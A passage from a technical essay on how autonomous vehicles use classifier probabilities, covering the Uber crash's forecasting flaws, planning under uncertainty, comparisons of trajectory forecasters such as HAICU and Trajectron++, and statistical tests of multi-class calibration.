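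Passing the whole vector of class probabilities to Uber's forecaster might not have prevented the crash. In the mixture formula, a crossing is likely only if some class with a substantial probability has crossing among its paths. The forecaster expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lane and "other" objects to stay still. It gave pedestrians away from a crosswalk no goal of crossing the road, although it could extend their observed movement if the label "pedestrian" persisted. Even a high pedestrian probability would therefore have done little on its own to predict the crossing, which required a better p(path | class) as well as a better p(class).

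A steadier label might not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the label had stayed the same just long enough for the forecaster to use some of the pedestrian's history, and both times it predicted that she would travel along the left lane. A tracker that combined frames could have become very confident in the label "vehicle", keeping her history but also the wrong goal. Her movement across the road was the most useful evidence, and it suggested that she was crossing, whatever her class.

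Uber changed the forecaster to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to consider crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians. Uber also removed the one-second suppression and allowed hard braking to make a collision less severe. In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. That software differed from the original in several ways, including how it classified her, so the simulation can't show how much of the improvement came from keeping the earlier positions.

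The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had been looking down for most of the last six seconds. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. Contributing factors included the pedestrian's drug impairment and weak state oversight of testing, but the investigators most emphasized Uber's inadequate safety culture. The company had no safety division, rarely checked recordings of its operators, and had cut the number of people in each car from two to one a few months earlier. It had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

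Uber's forecasting software did not include crossing away from a crosswalk among a pedestrian's goals. Yet Uber trained its operators to expect such crossings, and operators told investigators that they saw pedestrians do this routinely. The company's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times with that software.

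## What planners do with uncertainty, and what it changes on the road

A forecast can make a car safer only if the planner uses its probabilities. A planner can average penalties over several possible situations, cap the probability of a collision, choose actions partly for the information they will provide, or slow down when the classifier's output is uncertain. These methods use different parts of the probability vector, so an error that changes one planner's behaviour may not affect another's.

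### Averaging over possible situations

Detectors sometimes report a car that isn't there. A planner that treats every detection as real will brake or swerve, then abandon the maneuver when the detection disappears, typically within half a second. In *Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving*, Taş and Stiller (2020) propose weighting the planner's response by the probability that the object exists.

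Their planner works out two plans together, one that ignores the object and one that reacts to it. The plans share their first segment, which is the only part the car will drive before it plans again, and separate after that. The planner minimises

w_ignore · cost(ignoring plan) + w_react · cost(reacting plan)

For an accurate detector, the two weights are close to 1 − p and p, where p is the probability that the object exists. Suppose the car should not brake if the object is false and should brake at 3 metres per second squared if it is real, and that the penalty grows with the square of the deviation from the best response. With p = 0.2, the car starts by braking at 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 metres per second squared, which passengers would barely notice.

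A second rule covers the case where the unlikely object turns out to be real. The shared segment must leave the car able to stop before the nearest position the object could occupy, regardless of the object's probability. A wrong existence probability should then make the ride less comfortable without causing a collision, as long as the detector passes the object to the planner. The rule doesn't help if the detector has already deleted the object for its low score. Taş and Stiller describe the method but report no experiments.

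The same planner could split its plans by class, because different types of object can make different manoeuvres. But each extra plan takes more computation, and Taş and Stiller use only two. If one plan covers every class of object that might step into the road and the other covers the rest, only the total probability of each group affects the result.

### Capping the probability of a collision

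A chance constraint limits the probability of a collision, for example to 5%, and the planner looks for the best path within that limit. In practice the limit becomes a region that the car must stay out of. Suppose a forecaster predicts where the centre of another car will be in two seconds, with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) uncertainty of σ metres in every direction. The circle that contains the centre with probability p has the radius

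r = σ · √(−2 ln(1 − p))

For p = 95%, the radius is 2.45σ. The planner then adds the size of the vehicles. If both are 2 metres wide and side by side, their centres must be at least 2 + 2.45σ metres apart.

The table shows what happens if the true σ is 0.5 metres but the forecaster reports half or twice that.

| Forecast σ | Required distance between centres | True chance of a collision at that distance |
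|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 2.6 m | 11% |
| 0.5 m (correct) | 3.2 m | 0.7% |
| 1 m | 4.4 m | under 0.0001% |

When the forecast spread is too small, the circle that should contain the other car 95% of the time contains it only 53% of the time, and the planner accepts a path with more than twice the permitted risk. A spread that is too large prevents the planner from overtaking in ordinary lanes, because two cars in the middle of neighbouring 3.5-metre lanes are only 3.5 metres apart, centre to centre. The planner then has to stay behind the other car, or may find no permitted path.

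Even with the correct spread, the true risk of 0.7% is far below the 5% limit, because the circle allows for errors in every direction and most of them would put the other car harmlessly further forward, further back or further away. A planner that builds its region this way is more cautious than its stated limit requires, so it may drive better with a slightly understated spread.

Class probabilities affect the region through the forecast. Suppose an object will be in one place if it is a cyclist and 4 metres from there if it is a pedestrian, with a spread of 0.5 metres in each case. If the forecaster summarises both possibilities as one Gaussian, class probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give a spread of about 2 metres along the line between the two places. Overconfident probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a spread of 1.3 metres, so the region shrinks even though the object's motion has not changed.

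A single limit on collision probability also allows the same chance of hitting a child as of hitting a cardboard box. Designers can avoid this by setting a separate limit for each class or weighting collisions by severity, but the planner then needs accurate class probabilities to apply those limits or weights, as well as for the forecast.

*Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles by Quantifying Uncertainties* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested a chance constraint in CARLA, a driving simulator. One planner used the spread that a lidar detector estimated for each vehicle, a second used the same fixed spread for every vehicle, and a third used no spread. The first two applied the constraint with a 5% limit, and the third had no limit. Each planner ran 100 trials at several moments of two manoeuvres. In a lane change in dense traffic, averaged over four moments, the planner with estimated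 spreads found collision-free paths in 96% of trials, the one with a fixed spread in nearly 100%, and the one without a spread in 84%. In a left turn across traffic, the figures were 98%, 97% and 94%, respectively.

Allowing for uncertainty clearly helped, but estimating it for each object did not make the lane change safer than assuming a generous fixed spread. The estimates mainly made the planner less conservative. At the start of the lane change, its paths averaged 39 metres, compared with 47 with the fixed spread, and it found a path to the goal about twice as often.

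Li and colleagues used the class probabilities only to discard detections whose classification was very uncertain, because these are often false. This could be dangerous with more classes. The system could discard an object that is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a cyclist, even though the car should avoid it in either case.

### Looking again before deciding

A planner can also account for the information the car will have later. In belief planning, the planner represents its current information as a probability distribution, called a belief, and works out how each action would change both the situation and the belief. The standard mathematical model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

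Under the earlier cost table, hard braking has the lowest expected cost of the three actions for the vector (0.9, 0.1, 0), at 20. Suppose the car could instead slow slightly for half a second and look again, at a total cost of 2 if the road is clear and 30 if it then has to brake late. If the second look always shows whether the road is clear, the expected cost of waiting is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.8. If the second look reveals nothing, the car has to brake late anyway, and the cost is 30. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the second look shows whether the road is clear at least 40% of the time.

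The planner needs correct class probabilities for the current frame and a correct estimate of how informative the next frame will be. An overconfident classifier can mislead it about both, by understating the chance that the current classification is wrong and overstating how much the next frame will reduce the uncertainty.

Some robotics research shows how robots can use class probabilities. In *Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning with Uncertainty and Risk Awareness* (2024), a robot arm has to put all objects of one class into a bowl, and a sensible plan is to inspect likely candidates closely before picking them up. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Aware Semantic Localization and Mapping* (2021), a robot keeps a joint probability for the classes of all the objects it has seen, because one object's class can be evidence about another's. Two objects with three possible classes each have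 nine combinations. Ten objects with the twelve labels in ROS's message format would have about 62 billion, so a car would have to treat most objects as independent or consider only a few combinations.

Computation is the main obstacle to planning with uncertainty on the road. Taş and Stiller wrote in 2020 that newer solvers could handle general problems in real time by sampling possible futures, but three years later Li and colleagues still found very limited real-world use in driving. Taş and Stiller's planner uses an approximation that takes little computation: its two plans share a first segment, which keeps both open until the next observation. The planner doesn't choose actions to get a better view, such as moving sideways to see past a parked van.

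### Slowing down when the classifier is unsure

The simplest method needs no forecast. Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, fitted a small driverless racing car with a classifier that sorts the track ahead into seven classes, from a hard left through straight to a hard right. The car reduces its speed as the entropy of the classifier's output rises:

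| Entropy | Speed |
|---|---|
| below 2.2 | as requested |
| 2.2 to 2.3 | 90% |
| 2.3 to 2.4 | 80% |
| 2.4 to 2.6 | 60% |
| 2.6 and above | stop |

On a normal track, the car slowed only briefly, mostly near complicated turns. On a track with fallen and randomly placed cones, it stayed well below the requested speed and often nearly stopped. Manchingal and colleagues don't compare crashes or lap times with and without the rule, so the experiment shows that the mechanism works but not how much safer it makes the car.

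The thresholds are surprisingly high. Entropy over seven classes can't exceed about 2.8 bits, and an even split over four classes has an entropy of 2 bits, so the car would keep its full speed when four different track layouts were equally likely.

Entropy also ignores which classes are in doubt. In the person and animal example, the vectors (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1) both have an entropy of 0.47 bits, although the car should brake hard for one and only slow down for the other. An even choice between "car" and "van" has an entropy of 1 bit. The racing car would keep its full speed at both values, but a rule that slowed a car in proportion to entropy would slow it more for the harmless doubt between "car" and "van" than for a 10% chance of a person. Rules based on entropy may be a reasonable backup when the input is unfamiliar, but they can't replace a calculation that includes how bad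 each mistake would be.

### One planner, two forecasters

*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah et al., February 2026) is the most direct test of how forecast uncertainty affects driving. It compares the forecaster Trajectron++ with HAICU, the version of Trajectron++ that also receives class probabilities. Both were tested with the same planner, which follows a reference route, applies a chance constraint to every nearby vehicle, and replans at each time step.

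Both forecasters predict several possible paths for each vehicle, with a probability and a spread for each. The planner applies the chance constraint to every path, however improbable. Its first action has to suit all of them, but later actions can differ from path to path. The probability of a path therefore affects how the planner weighs progress and comfort, but not how much room it leaves.

Shah and colleagues trained both forecasters on PUP, the Tokyo dataset with class probabilities, and tested the planner in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded driving. The tests were closed-loop, so the car's actions affected what happened next, and other vehicles reacted to the car. A third forecaster predicted that every vehicle would keep its speed and direction. The table gives nuPlan's overall score, progress relative to the recorded human driver, and the time until the car would hit something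 if everything kept moving as it was. The values after ± are standard errors.

| Forecaster | Horizon | Score | Progress | Time to collision (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 3 s | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.85 ± 0.09 | 0.89 ± 0.63 |
| HAICU | 3 s | 0.72 ± 0.05 | 0.73 ± 0.08 | 1.44 ± 0.57 |
| Constant velocity | 3 s | 0.70 ± 0.04 | 0.78 ± 0.08 | 0.71 ± 0.36 |
| Trajectron++ | 8 s | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 0.43 ± 0.11 | 1.19 ± 0.40 |
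| HAICU | 8 s | 0.79 ± 0.04 | 0.68 ± 0.08 | 2.52 ± 0.65 |
| Constant velocity | 8 s | 0.72 ± 0.04 | 0.77 ± 0.07 | 1.69 ± 0.75 |

The clearest result is HAICU's lead over Trajectron++ at 8 seconds. The gap of 0.24 is more than three times its standard error, assuming the two sets of runs are independent. At 3 seconds the gap is 0.08, only slightly more than one standard error. HAICU's lead over the constant-velocity forecaster is 0.02 at 3 seconds and 0.07 at 8 seconds, and neither is convincing. The differences in time to collision are also within two standard errors. A scene-by-scene comparison might be more precise.

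The researchers attribute HAICU's advantage to better-calibrated forecasts, and the better calibration to its use of class uncertainty. Their own results cast doubt on both claims. nuPlan supplies no class probabilities, so HAICU had no informative class vector in these tests. Training with class vectors may have improved its forecasts in general, but the planner didn't benefit from information that a particular object might be a pedestrian.

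HAICU's forecasts were also no better calibrated than Trajectron++'s by the usual measure, expected calibration error. For positions, this measure compares the probability a forecast assigns to a region with how often the true position falls inside it. In nuPlan, the error at 8 seconds was 0.13 for both models, and at 3 seconds it was 0.19 for HAICU and 0.17 for Trajectron++. The constant-velocity forecaster's error was 0.14 at 8 seconds and 0.08 at 3 seconds.

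HAICU had a better log-loss, averaging 1.95 at 8 seconds compared with 3.29 for Trajectron++ (lower is better). The published entropies imply that its forecasts had a typical spread of about 1 metre, compared with 2.4 metres for Trajectron++. With a 95% circle, those spreads would add 2.3 and 5.9 metres to the region the car must avoid, which could explain why Trajectron++ made so little progress. At 3 seconds the spreads were nearly equal, at 0.17 and 0.20 metres, and the scores were closer too.

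Shah and colleagues conclude that the quality of the whole distribution predicts driving performance better than the accuracy of the predicted positions does. The two learned forecasters fit this conclusion, since HAICU drove better than Trajectron++ despite a larger position error at 8 seconds (5.7 metres against 4.7, for the best of five predicted paths). But the constant-velocity forecaster also drove better than Trajectron++, even though its log-loss was far worse, at 1,720, because it used a fixed spread of only 14 centimetres. Its position error was the smallest of the three, at 3.9 metres, and the researchers note that many vehicles in nuPlan move at nearly constant speed.

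### Stretching and shrinking the forecasts

In a further test, Shah and colleagues changed only the spread of the forecasts, multiplying the forecasters' covariances (squared spreads) by factors from 1/4 to 5 before passing them to the planner.

| Factor | Spread | HAICU score | Trajectron++ score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 50% | 0.76 ± 0.04 | 0.58 ± 0.06 |
| 1/3 | 58% | 0.77 ± 0.04 | 0.58 ± 0.05 |
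| 1/2 | 71% | 0.71 ± 0.04 | 0.58 ± 0.06 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.73 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.06 |
| 2 | 141% | 0.71 ± 0.05 | 0.52 ± 0.05 |
| 3 | 173% | 0.64 ± 0.05 | 0.51 ± 0.06 |
| 4 | 200% | 0.66 ± 0.05 | 0.43 ± 0.05 |
| 5 | 224% | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.47 ± 0.04 |

HAICU scored highest with its spread cut to 58%, and the researchers infer that its forecasts were too cautious. But the improvement from 0.73 to 0.77 is within the margin of error. It is also smaller than the unexplained difference between HAICU's unscaled score of 0.73 here and its 0.79 in the main test. Part of the improvement may also come from the planner. Shah and colleagues' region leaves more room than the chosen limit requires, as the example of two cars side by side shows, although they describe it as the smallest that guarantees the limit. A planner that leaves extra room can benefit from a narrower spread even when the forecast is correct.

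Smaller regions also shortened the time to collision. With a quarter of the covariance, HAICU's time to collision fell from 3.2 to 2.3 seconds, while its progress rose from 0.60 to 0.70. Large spreads lowered both forecasters' scores, which is better evidence that the spread matters than the small gain from shrinking it.

HAICU's narrower forecasts can't fully explain its advantage. If this test used the 8-second forecasts, as the scores suggest, halving Trajectron++'s spread made its forecasts almost as narrow as HAICU's but raised its score only to 0.58. HAICU must also have been better at placing its forecasts, or at assigning uncertainty to the right vehicles. Shah and colleagues show a scene in which HAICU predicts a following car's possible right turn and Trajectron++ doesn't.

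An earlier comparison of the same two forecasters found a much smaller effect. According to Toyota Research Institute's *On the Importance of Uncertainty Calibration in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2024), HAICU's predictions were measurably better, but the resulting plans were similar. That test was open-loop, meaning it put the car back on its recorded path after every step, so small differences couldn't build up.

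Together, the two studies support the use of better forecast distributions in long-range planning, but they provide little evidence on whether class probabilities need to be calibrated. Testing this would require an experiment that keeps the forecaster, planner and scenes the same and changes only the class vectors, for example by recalibrating them.

### Calibrated forecasts in a crowd

Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, came closer to isolating the effect of calibration, though for positions rather than classes. They trained each of four pedestrian forecasters twice, once with log-loss and once with a loss that pushes each predicted region to contain the true position as often as its stated probability implies. They then used the forecasts to steer a simulated 40-centimetre-wide robot through recorded crowds from four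 datasets.

The new loss improved calibration in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The robot's collision rate fell in ten, rose in five and stayed the same in one. The largest fall was from 29% to 15%, in the densest crowd. Three of the five increases came from one set of recordings, made outside a hotel, where calibration improved in every case. Some of the differences are tiny. One of the sets has only 44 scenarios, so a single collision there changes the rate by more than two percentage points.

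In one case the better-calibrated forecasts were much less accurate, with an average position error of 3.3 metres instead of 1.1, but collisions still fell from 20% to 9%. The robot's path became longer in 15 of the 16 comparisons, usually by a few per cent, because the planner made wider detours or waited. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues consider this an acceptable trade-off for fewer intrusions on people's personal space. A car has less room for detours than a robot on a pavement, so the trade-off might be worse on the road.

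### Scoring errors by their effect on the plan

Engineers can find out whether a perception error matters without waiting for a collision. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, score each error by how much it changes the planner's preferences. Their method takes the best action given what is really there, calculates how far its expected advantage over each alternative falls when the planner uses the perceived scene instead, and uses the largest fall as the score.

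In the person and animal example, suppose the true vector is (0.9, 0.1, 0) and the classifier returns (0.9, 0, 0.1). The expected loss from hard braking is 80 lower than from keeping speed under the true vector, but 10 higher under the reported one, so braking's advantage falls by 90. Its advantage over slowing falls by 38, and the score is the larger fall, 90. An ordinary test of the top class would detect no error, because both vectors give that class a probability of 0.9.

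Li and Yang also prove that any error splits into a part that changes the comparison between two actions and a part that doesn't. In their example, a car 2 metres wide can keep going or brake hard, and perception wrongly places a roadside traffic cone in its path. Only a third of the error, measured by its squared size, affects the choice. This generalizes the earlier result that a planner choosing between slowing and braking needs just one weighted sum of the class probabilities.

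A larger change in the car's path isn't always more harmful, so comparing the path with and without the error can be misleading, though it would be simpler. An error that sends the car on a wide detour around a cone that doesn't exist does much less harm than one that shifts its path slightly into a real cone.

Contrary to common sense, missing a distant obstacle can score worse than missing a nearer one. In one test, a car travelling at 14 metres per second needed about 30 metres to stop, and its detector missed a stationary obstacle. The miss scored worst when the obstacle was 30 metres ahead. At 20 metres the car would have hit it even if the detector had worked, so missing it made less difference.

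The planner-based score also changed which detector looked best. During 15 rounds of training, a standard detection score kept rising, but the planner-based score hardly improved after the seventh round. When ten human drivers judged pairs of scenes on which the two scores disagreed, they sided with the planner-based score 82% of the time. They sided with it 61% of the time when it was compared with an earlier score based on changes in the car's path.

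Li and Yang tested their score with false objects, missed objects and errors in position, direction, speed and size, but not with controlled errors in class probabilities. The formula can also handle class-probability errors, provided the planner's costs depend on class. The score's main limitation is that its results apply to one planner. A car with stronger brakes has a different worst distance, and bad perception would score well if the planner's cost table were bad. The score also measures individual errors against a labelled scene, so a low average doesn't show that the probabilities are calibrated.

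### Cars without a class vector

All of this assumes that perception passes probabilities to a planner. An end-to-end network may pass on only learned features, which are lists of numbers with no fixed meaning, leaving no class vector to calibrate. The same training also sets the trade-offs between outcomes, so engineers can't tell whether a bad decision came from a wrong probability or a wrong trade-off. Learning the trade-offs is still part of the appeal of end-to-end driving. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla switched to it after finding human values very hard to write into code.

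The objection is correct for a network that turns pixels into steering commands and outputs nothing else. Engineers can still check its behaviour and any probabilities it assigns to possible paths. But they can't read off the probability of a pedestrian or use Li and Yang's score, which compares a perceived scene with the true one. Li and Yang did apply the score to a neural planner, using path probabilities in place of a utility function, but that planner received its objects from a separate detector.

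Not all operators have gone that far. Waymo (2026) argues that a purely end-to-end system could fail in ways nobody can explain, and says the separate safety system that checks its cars' planned paths is non-negotiable. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, made a similar case in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), noting that even the best AI models still hallucinate. A diagram in Tsui (2026, *ML at Waymo*) shows the same mix of explicit objects and learned features that Waymo described in 2025. Understanding AI reports that EMMA, a Waymo research model that maps camera data directly to planned paths, also outputs the objects it detects.

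These are companies' descriptions of their own products, and Waymo has a commercial interest in the contrast with Tesla. An explicit list of objects also doesn't prove that each object has a full probability vector. But a safety system that can reject a path needs a threshold for how likely it must be that a person is in the way. If it uses class probabilities for this, the low probabilities in the vector matter as much as they do in the older design.

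Some end-to-end research systems use class probabilities directly. Ryu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SUPER-AD*, built a camera-only network that proposes several paths and also predicts class probabilities for every pixel of an overhead map. It adds up the probabilities of the drivable classes to get p, and then gives the pixel the score

score = p · (1 − H) + 0.5 · H

where H is the entropy of the choice between drivable and not drivable, from 0 to 1. A pixel with p = 0.9 has an entropy of 0.47 and a score of 0.71. Each path's rating depends on its worst pixel, so a single doubtful patch can rule out an otherwise good path.

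On difficult scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark, where other vehicles don't react to the car, allowing for uncertainty raised the overall score from 66.6 to 69.2 out of 100. Ryu and colleagues also report high calibration errors in existing end-to-end systems. Their formula needs an accurate total probability for the drivable classes, but not an accurate probability for each class. Confusing a pedestrian with a wall wouldn't change the formula's result, because the car can't drive through either, but it would matter if the planner had to predict which one might move.

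## Testing whether the whole vector can be trusted

Trackers, forecasters and planners combine the entries of a probability vector in different ways, so an engineer wants to know that the whole vector is calibrated. Testing full-vector calibration directly from its definition means collecting all the inputs that received the same vector and counting how often each class occurs among them. No test set is large enough for this when there are more than a few classes.

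### Too many vectors to count

Classifiers hardly ever return exactly the same vector twice, so suppose the engineer rounds every probability to a multiple of one tenth. Each vector then divides ten tenths among K classes, and the number of ways to do this is

C(K + 9, K − 1)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things out of n.

| Classes | Possible vectors | Objects needed for 100 per vector |
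|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66 | 6,600 |
| 10 (as in nuScenes) | 92,378 | 9.2 million |
| 19 (as in Cityscapes) | 13,123,110 | 1.3 billion |

A class-wise test with the same rounding needs only 11 groups per class, or 110 groups for ten classes.

Real classifiers usually assign nearly all the probability to one class, so an engineer could check the most common vectors with far less data. But the vectors that give a person a probability of a few per cent are not among the most common. Rounding to tenths is also too coarse for these vectors. In the earlier braking example, the car should slow down when the probability of a person exceeds 0.33% and brake hard above 4.5%, and both thresholds round to zero. Rounding to hundredths instead gives ten classes about 4.3 trillion possible vectors.

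### A limit that no test can avoid

A cleverer test might not need to count every vector separately. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024), in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, prove that this hope fails in general. Any test that reliably accepts calibrated classifiers and rejects those at a distance α or more from calibration needs at least

n ≥ (c/α)^((K − 1)/2)

labelled examples, where c is a fixed constant and K is large enough. Every two extra classes multiply the requirement by c/α, so it grows exponentially.

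The proof compares two classifiers that return the same set of widely separated vectors, all equally often. For the first, the true class is drawn again each time a vector is returned, using the probabilities in that vector, so the classifier has full-vector calibration. For the second, each vector's true class is drawn once with those probabilities and then fixed. For example, the objects that receive the vector (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) could all be animals. The second classifier is badly wrong about every vector, but its results can't be distinguished from those of the first until some vector appears a second time.

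By the birthday paradox, the first repeat among N equally common vectors comes after about 1.25 × √N draws. With probabilities rounded to tenths, that is about 380 draws for ten classes and 4,500 for nineteen. With ten classes and probabilities rounded to hundredths, it is about 2.6 million. The first two numbers are small, so the theorem does not show that a ten-class driving classifier is untestable. The theorem also gives no value for c, and it concerns the worst possible pattern of errors.

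Real classifiers probably have smoother errors, so similar vectors are wrong in similar ways. This assumption makes consistent estimates possible, but Hegazy and colleagues note that the amount of data required still grows exponentially with the number of classes. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) still lists efficient and meaningful notions of calibration for several classes as an open question.

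### Small probabilities need many cases

Rare classes are hard to test even one at a time. Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 objects a 1% chance of being a person, and this is correct. The expected number of people is ten, and the standard error of the observed rate is

√(0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000) = 0.31 percentage points

The observed rate will usually fall between about 0.4% and 1.6%. The standard error alone is about as large as the 0.33% threshold for slowing down.

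At the threshold, 1,000 objects would include only three or four people on average, with a 4% chance of including none. An engineer who wants a standard error of one tenth of the probability needs about 100 people in the sample, whatever the probability is. This takes about 2,100 objects at 4.5% and 30,000 at 0.33%. The objects in each sample have to share nearly the same predicted probability, and they have to be different objects, not consecutive frames of the same one.

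*Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates* (2025) gives a rough idea of how many cases a calibration test needs in a simpler problem, where each prediction is a single average. In simulations with a 5% false-alarm rate, a standard test reliably detected a large miscalibration with more than 10,000 cases. Even with 50,000 cases, it detected a small one only about 60% of the time.

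### Testing one class at a time, or groups of classes

*Bandwidth Selection in Kernel Density Estimation for Model Calibration* (2026) recommends measuring calibration separately for each class, especially when some classes are much rarer than others. This requires enough data in every bin of every class. *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* (2025) derives a bound on the sampling error in each bin. With ten classes, ten bins per class, 1,000 cases in a bin and 95% confidence, the bound is 6.4 percentage points. It is conservative, particularly for small probabilities, but it has to hold for all hundred bins at once.

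A class-wise test also misses errors in the combined probability of several classes. Gopalan and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is calibrated for cats and for dogs but not for "cat or dog". A planner that treats pedestrians and cyclists alike has the same problem, because it uses the probability of "pedestrian or cyclist". The invented classifier below returns three vectors equally often, with entries in the order pedestrian, cyclist, car, nothing.

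| Predicted vector | True class frequencies |
|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) |
| (0.2, 0.0, 0.3, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.0, 0.4, 0.5) |
| (0.0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | (0.0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.4) |

Each class is calibrated when checked on its own. For example, the two groups that receive a pedestrian probability of 0.2 contain 30% and 10% pedestrians, which averages to 20%. But in the top row, the predicted probability of "pedestrian or cyclist" is 0.4, while the true figure is 60%.

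Gopalan and colleagues propose a form of calibration that covers every possible set of classes. They show that, for a given tolerance, the effort of checking it grows only polynomially with the number of classes, though the exponent rises as the tolerance shrinks. With ten classes, an engineer could check all 511 sets (a set and its complement are covered by the same test), but if each test had a 5% false-alarm rate, a perfectly calibrated classifier would fail about 26 of them on average.

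With three classes, checking sets of classes adds nothing, because "person or animal" is just the opposite of "nothing". The six-vector classifier that made a car worse off than having no classifier would pass all of these tests.

### Drawing the errors

Vaicenavicius and colleagues devised a multidimensional reliability diagram that shows such errors. It divides the probability triangle into small cells and draws an arrow in each one from the average predicted vector to the observed class frequencies. The six-vector classifier would produce six arrows, including one for group A from (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) to (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), while a calibrated classifier would produce none.

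A full diagram works for up to four classes. To draw one for CIFAR-10, the researchers merged its ten classes into three groups. A driving team could merge its classes into people, vehicles and everything else, but the diagram would then not show when the model confuses pedestrians with cyclists.

Any test that sorts predictions into cells or bins can overestimate or underestimate calibration error. With little data, the measured error can come from chance alone. If a calibrated classifier gives 25 objects a probability of 0.5, the observed rate will differ from 50% by eight percentage points on average. Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove that with a lot of data and fixed bins, the measured error tends to be too low, because opposite errors within a bin cancel. Hegazy and colleagues cite a proof that for any choice of bins, there is a classifier whose binned top-class error differs from the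 true error by at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1.

An engineer can judge a measured calibration error by simulating the errors a calibrated classifier would produce by chance. The engineer draws simulated true classes from the classifier's own probabilities, recalculates the error, and repeats this many times. If few of the simulated errors are as large as the measured one, the classifier is probably miscalibrated. A classifier with a small measured error can fail this test while one with a larger error passes, because their predicted probabilities are spread differently. *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions* (2026) found that ECE also fluctuates with sample size, which makes it difficult to set a pass mark.

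### Comparing pairs of predictions

Kernel tests avoid bins altogether. Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019), in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, start from the difference between what happened and what the classifier predicted. For input i, let y_ik be 1 if its true class is k and 0 otherwise. For every pair of inputs i and j, they calculate

h_ij = similarity(p_i, p_j) · Σ_k (y_ik − p_ik)(y_jk − p_jk)

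and average the result over all pairs. The similarity is a function, called a kernel, that is highest for identical vectors and falls as they move apart. If the classifier has full-vector calibration, the differences are pure chance and the average is close to zero. If similar vectors are wrong in the same direction, their products tend to be positive.

In group A of the six-vector classifier, the average difference is (0.1, −0.1, 0), so a pair of inputs from this group contributes 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 on average. The other groups have errors of the same size. If only identical vectors count as similar, one pair in six contributes, and the overall value is 0.0033. If all vectors counted as equally similar, the errors of different groups would cancel and the value would be zero. Widmann and colleagues prove that with suitable kernels the true value is zero only for a classifier with full-vector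 calibration.

A value of 0.0033 has no useful unit, and an engineer can't tell from it whether the classifier is dangerous. Widmann and colleagues therefore convert it into a p-value, the probability that a calibrated classifier would produce a value at least as high. They tried this on simulated predictions with ten classes and only 250 cases per test. Their best test rejected calibrated predictions about as often as it should and detected miscalibrated ones well. The simulation test based on ECE rejected calibrated predictions too often. The measured ECE also rose with the number of classes, even for calibrated predictions.

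The errors in these trials were very large, though. In one, half of the true classes were replaced with class 1, and in the other, the true class was unrelated to the prediction. The earlier classifier that gave a person 0.5% instead of 5% in one case out of a thousand would be much harder to detect. Only one pair in a million consists of two such cases, and each such pair contributes about 0.004, so the error raises the average by only four billionths. The lower bound applies here too, since no test can tell Gopalan and colleagues' two classifiers apart before a vector repeats.

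Newer kernel tests are designed to run faster. In one comparison, *Fast and Scalable Score-Based Kernel Calibration Tests* found that the 2019 kind detected errors better in small samples, though the setting favoured it. Lane points out that p-values are also limited because no real classifier is perfectly calibrated, so every one will fail the test with enough data.

### Log loss and the Brier score

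Log-loss and the Brier score, both proper scoring rules, need no bins or kernels. Log-loss is much more sensitive to differences between small probabilities. If a person is present, lowering the person's probability from 1% to 0.1% raises the log-loss from 4.6 to 6.9. With the rest of the probability on "nothing", the Brier score rises only from 1.96 to 2.00. A single zero for a class that turns out to be present makes the log-loss infinite.

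Neither the log-loss nor the Brier score tests calibration alone, because both also depend on how well the classifier separates the classes. When Vaicenavicius and colleagues trained a small network to read handwritten digits, the versions with the lowest log-loss quite consistently failed their calibration test. However, the scores do detect classifiers that are calibrated but useless. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, took an image classifier with 85% accuracy and replaced its confidence in every prediction with its average accuracy on held-out images. The ECE fell from 9.4% to 0.2% while the accuracy stayed the same. Those two numbers alone would suggest an improvement, but the log-loss more than doubled, from 0.65 to 1.45, and the Brier score rose from 0.23 to 0.28. Chidambaram and Ge recommend always reporting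 a proper score alongside the calibration error.

### Why a lower calibration error can mean worse decisions

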